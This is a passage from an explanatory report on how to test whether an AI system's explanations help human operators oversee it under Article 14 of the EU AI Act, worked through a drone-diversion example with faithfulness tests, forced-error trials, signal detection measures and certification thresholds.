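1. Who: a trained operator with all four drones in the air.
2. What: say whether the drone would still divert if its predicted charge at site A were 12% instead of 3%.
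3. By when: before the 20 seconds run out.
4. How reliably: in nine cases out of ten, for example, over a number of cases that the manufacturer fixes in advance.

Each of these choices can make the test too easy. Operators who had a minute to answer and only one drone to watch would score well, but their scores would be a poor guide to how they would do on a normal shift.

### Checklists and trials

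*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to experiments with real overseers. Its sample checklist items come almost directly from Article 14, and include whether the overseer knows about the tendency to trust AI too much, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether the system has a stop button. An auditor could check all of these in an afternoon, but Drone 3 could pass even if its screen gave wind as the reason for every diversion, whatever the actual cause.

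In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs and intervene correctly. This tests oversight directly, but Langer and colleagues point out that it requires people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction and often several studies, and that the results may not carry over to another workplace. They suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the checklist's results are unclear. That seems reasonable for a recruiter who has a day to review a decision. But a checklist cannot settle whether an operator with 20 seconds to veto a decision will notice a bad one and intervene correctly, so the manufacturer might as well plan the experiment from the start.

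Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), combines the two approaches in a non-binding guide to Article 14. Most of the guide resembles a checklist. It lists 32 documents for providers and deployers to prepare, and a separate questionnaire lets them assess themselves. But it also recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether people catch them. In one example, an insulin pump's software proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor must mark it as wrong and enter the right one. The provider builds this mode, and the deployer uses it before release and in training.

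The forced-error mode is the most useful part of the guide for testing explanations, but AESIA doesn't set a pass mark for it. One of the 32 documents describes how the mode works, and none records how well people did. A deployer could therefore have a complete file even if its operators missed every planted error. The mode also needs to mix sound proposals with the wrong ones, because an operator who vetoes everything will catch every error.

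A manufacturer can test explanations by measuring delivery, faithfulness, comprehension and decisions. It makes sense to measure them in that order, because the first two need fewer people and a failure in either makes the later measurements pointless.

### Delivery within the time available

The tester starts a clock when Drone 3 announces its diversion, then records when the full message appears and when the operator responds.

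Software can test the first part by itself, with hundreds of simulated diversions on the control room's own equipment. If 1% of messages were late, the chance of no late messages in 300 attempts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 attempts with no late messages are good evidence that fewer than 1% arrive late under those conditions, while 60 such attempts only support a limit of about 5%.

The second part needs operators who are busy with the other three drones. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, includes measuring operators' average reaction time in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). An average can hide missed deadlines, so the tester should also count late responses. The test should also include cases in which two drones divert at once.

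### Faithfulness of the stated reason

To test faithfulness, the tester replays a diversion in a simulator that runs the drone's real planning software, changes the stated cause and leaves everything else alone. Suppose the message gives low charge as the reason, while the wind is also strong:

| Change in the simulator | What the drone does | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Charge at site A raised to 12% | Continues to A | The diversion depended on the charge |
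| Charge at site A raised to 12% | Still diverts | Something else was enough to cause a diversion |
| Wind reduced | Still diverts | The diversion did not depend on the wind |
| Wind reduced | Continues to A | The message left out a cause that mattered |

The second row doesn't prove that the message was false. If the planner has one rule about charge and another about wind, either may be enough to produce the decision, and removing one leaves the other in force. The tester can check whether the new message, with the charge at 12%, shows the wind as the reason, as it should. If it still shows the charge, it is wrong. Tests with only one possible cause present avoid much of this ambiguity.

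The altered situation also has to be physically possible. For example, if the tester raises the predicted charge without raising the battery voltage, the planner may react to the mismatch rather than to the higher charge. If the agent's choices vary from run to run, the tester has to run each version repeatedly, as with the database agent's 40 test runs.

These tests can run overnight without an operator. They could also help a company meet EASA's objective on validity, for which the agency suggests no method. Their main limit is that the tester can only change causes that someone has thought of, so a planner that reacts to a camera fault nobody considered could pass every test.

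### Comprehension

A faithful message can still confuse operators. To check whether they understand it, the tester freezes the simulation, as in SAGAT, and asks them to predict what the drone will do next.

The test question has to require a prediction that the message doesn't already contain. An operator who has just read "diverting to site B" can say that the drone will go to site B without understanding the decision. It is better to ask what the drone will do if another aircraft occupies site B, or if the wind drops and the charge stays the same.

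The tester should also balance the scenes, so that nobody can score well by always answering "continue", and compare the results with those of operators who saw the announcement without an explanation.

Some scenes should show the drone making a mistake. If a faulty sensor reads 8 points too low, an operator who understands the drone will predict a needless diversion. Predicting such mistakes comes close to what Article 14 means by understanding a system's limitations.

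The same article also covers awareness of automation bias, which is harder to test. An operator could answer every question about it correctly and still accept whatever the drone proposes, so the tester also has to count how often the operator accepts or rejects its proposals in practice. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss the difficulty of enforcing the awareness requirement in law.

### Decisions: a worked trial

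Suppose the manufacturer recruits two similar groups of operators and gives each the same 60 proposed diversions, 30 sound and 30 wrong. One group sees only the announcement, and the other also sees the explanation. A response after 20 seconds counts as an acceptance, as it would in flight. All the figures are invented.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diversions vetoed | 18 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
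| Sound diversions vetoed by mistake | 3 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Correct decisions | 45 of 60 (75%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |

The explanations seem to help, and the manufacturer could truthfully advertise a gain of five percentage points. But half the diversions in the trial were wrong, and nobody would fly a drone that bad. Suppose only 2% of its real proposals are wrong. In 1,000 proposals there are then 20 wrong ones and 980 sound ones, and the same veto rates give very different totals:

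| Per 1,000 real proposals | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diversions vetoed | 12 | 16 |
| Sound diversions vetoed by mistake | 98 | 196 |
| Correct decisions | 894 (89.4%) | 800 (80%) |

With the explanations, the operator catches 4 more errors but makes 98 more mistaken vetoes, so accuracy now falls by more than nine points. Without an operator, the drone would be right 980 times.

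#### The cost of each mistake

Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, though they are rarely equally bad. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, instead judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. EDPS (2025) also defines effective oversight by its tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

Let M be the average cost of missing a wrong proposal and V the average cost of vetoing a sound one. The explanations are worth having if

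4 × M > 98 × V, or M / V > 24.5

A missed error therefore has to cost at least 24.5 times as much as a mistaken veto for the explanations to be worthwhile. Without explanations, the operator prevents 12 errors but makes 98 mistaken vetoes, so if M / V is below about 8.2, the company would lose less by accepting every proposal. Between 8.2 and 24.5, it would do best with an operator who sees only the announcement.

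For the agent that deletes database records, a wrong deletion might cost €10,000 and a needless refusal €20 of an engineer's time. If engineers reacted to its explanations as these operators did, the explanations would save €40,000 per 1,000 proposals and cost €1,960, so the company should keep them.

For Drone 3 the answer could be the opposite. A needless diversion might cost €200 because someone has to drive out to collect the drone. Vetoing a sound diversion sends a drone with little charge towards a site it may not reach. If this sometimes destroys the drone, the average cost might be €500. The explanations would then save €800 and cost €49,000. The company should redesign them, or limit the veto to cases in which the operator has information that the planner lacks.

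#### Better judgement or more vetoes?

The operators with explanations vetoed more of everything. They may have become better at telling wrong diversions from sound ones, or just more suspicious. Signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to oversight, separates the two possibilities. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use these formulas:

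d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

In the trial, H is the share of wrong diversions that operators veto, and F is the share of sound diversions that they veto. Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. The sensitivity d′ measures how well operators distinguish wrong diversions from sound ones. The criterion c measures how much evidence they need before they veto.

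With the explanations, d′ rises only from 1.53 to 1.68, while c drops from 0.51 to 0, so most of the change is a greater readiness to veto. If the manufacturer had instead told the first group to be more suspicious, and their d′ had stayed the same, they could also have caught 24 errors, with about 7 mistaken vetoes instead of 6.

Benk and Miller found a similar pattern in an experiment with 290 people, who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had help from a simulated AI system that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the five designs. But people who received a recommendation needed less evidence than people working alone to say that the theme was present, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. Knowing more about the task did not prevent this shift. A fifth group explored the evidence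 without a recommendation and needed about as much evidence as people working alone, but took 48.5 seconds per decision, which is too slow for Drone 3.

#### How uncertain a small trial is

Sixty decisions per group are too few to settle any of this. These are the usual 95% intervals for the differences between the two groups:

| Effect of the explanations | Observed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
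| Wrong diversions vetoed | +20 points | −3 to +43 |
| Sound diversions vetoed | +10 points | −8 to +28 |
| Accuracy in the trial | +5 points | −10 to +20 |

All three intervals include zero. The explanations might cause anywhere from 77 fewer to 273 more mistaken vetoes per 1,000 real proposals. The break-even figure of 24.5 is therefore also very uncertain.

The manufacturer would need about 80 wrong diversions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80% in the share of errors caught. It would need about 200 sound diversions per group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in mistaken vetoes. These numbers are enough only if every decision is independent. If six operators each make dozens of decisions, one unusually cautious person can shift the result, so recruiting more operators helps more than giving the same ones more cases.

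A trial in which half the decisions are wrong keeps operators alert, but they may stop checking when only one in fifty is wrong. Both veto rates could therefore be lower in real use, and a larger trial would not fix this. A trial with a realistic error rate would avoid the problem, but it would need 1,500 decisions to include 30 errors.

Planting occasional errors during normal work takes fewer resources, but AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because in production they could lead to real mistakes. EDPS's checklist, by contrast, includes regular planted anomalies wherever they don't harm individuals or operators' performance. For Drone 3, the company could occasionally add a simulated fifth drone to the screen. Errors planted there would not directly put real aircraft at risk, but the extra work might distract the operator from the real drones.

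### What a certifier can accept

Data Protection Report explains that under the AI Act, either the provider or an independent notified body assesses whether a high-risk system conforms. The company that built the system can therefore be the one that assesses it, which makes the quality of the evidence more important.

Documents are adequate evidence that a stop button exists, that operators attended training or that the system keeps logs, but not that an explanation is faithful or that people use it well. To test faithfulness, a certifier should choose the test cases and run them on the version that will fly, since a supplier who knows the cases in advance could adjust the messages to fit them. To test whether operators understand the explanations and make good decisions with them, the certifier needs the individual results, including late responses. The certifier also needs a description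 of who took part, because results from students with one drone are weak evidence of how the company's operators will perform with four.

The certifier should also consider the confidence interval, not just the average. Operators with explanations caught 24 of 30 errors (80%), but that result is compatible with a true rate of 63%. If the pass mark is 70%, the trial hasn't shown that the system meets it.

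Records from real use can add to this evidence. AESIA recommends logging both the system's proposed action and the person's final choice. EDPS's checklist suggests tracking how often people override the system and how many errors they catch. The override rate is easy to count but hard to interpret. In the worked example it rises from 110 to 212 per 1,000 proposals, and 196 of those 212 vetoes are mistakes. The company can't directly observe what a vetoed diversion would have led to, so it would have to replay a sample in the simulator to estimate how many vetoes were right.

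#### Who sets the thresholds

The AI Act sets no passing thresholds for any of the four measurements. The European draft on human oversight might set some, but according to DIN's contents list, the draft's clause on testing for automation bias takes up less than a page, which leaves little room for a detailed procedure.

For now, the provider mostly has to set its own thresholds. Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant, especially if an auditor accepts a justification the provider wrote afterwards. Setting the thresholds before the trial makes it much harder to justify whatever result comes out. For example, a provider that has committed to "at least 70% of errors caught and at most 10% of sound proposals vetoed" can't switch to overall accuracy when 20% of sound proposals turn out to have been vetoed.

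The manufacturer is well placed to set the delivery and faithfulness thresholds, which depend mostly on the technology. It is less well placed to judge the harm from each mistake. The electricity company knows what a lost drone costs it, but people under the flight path would bear some of the harm and have no part in the trial. A public authority should therefore set, or at least approve, the limit on serious risks to third parties.

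### What to test again after an update

*On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements*, a later version of the paper by Langer and colleagues, lists deciding when to update the tests as one of the main complications. AESIA advises taking special care when a new version changes the data or the model. EDPS's checklist includes re-evaluating the oversight procedure after each update, because a change in the system's logic can make earlier training obsolete.

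The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which broadly means an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A routine retraining that the provider planned from the start may not count, even though it can change the reasons on the operator's screen. The manufacturer therefore needs its own rules, perhaps these:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
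|---|---|
| Retrained planner, same messages | Software timing and faithfulness every time; comprehension and decisions if the drone now behaves differently or makes different mistakes |
| New wording, same planner | Faithfulness, operators' response times, comprehension and decisions |
| Eight drones per operator instead of four | Delivery and decisions |
| New operators | Comprehension, and a short set of forced errors |

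The timing and faithfulness tests need no operators once the simulator exists, so the manufacturer can run them on every version and hold back any that fails. Trials with operators are too expensive to run on every version. The manufacturer could repeat them when the automatic tests show that the drone's decisions have changed by more than an agreed amount, and at least once a year, because operators' habits change even without a software update.

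An update that improves the drone can also change whether its explanations are worth having. Suppose a missed error does 30 times as much harm as a mistaken veto. If 2% of proposals are wrong, the break-even ratio is 24.5, so the explanations are worth having. If a new planner cuts the error rate to 1% and operators react as before, 1,000 proposals contain only 10 errors. The explanations then help operators catch 2 more of these errors but cause 99 more mistaken vetoes, which raises the break-even ratio to 49.5. The explanations would now do more harm than good, even though they are just as faithful and operators understand them just as well.
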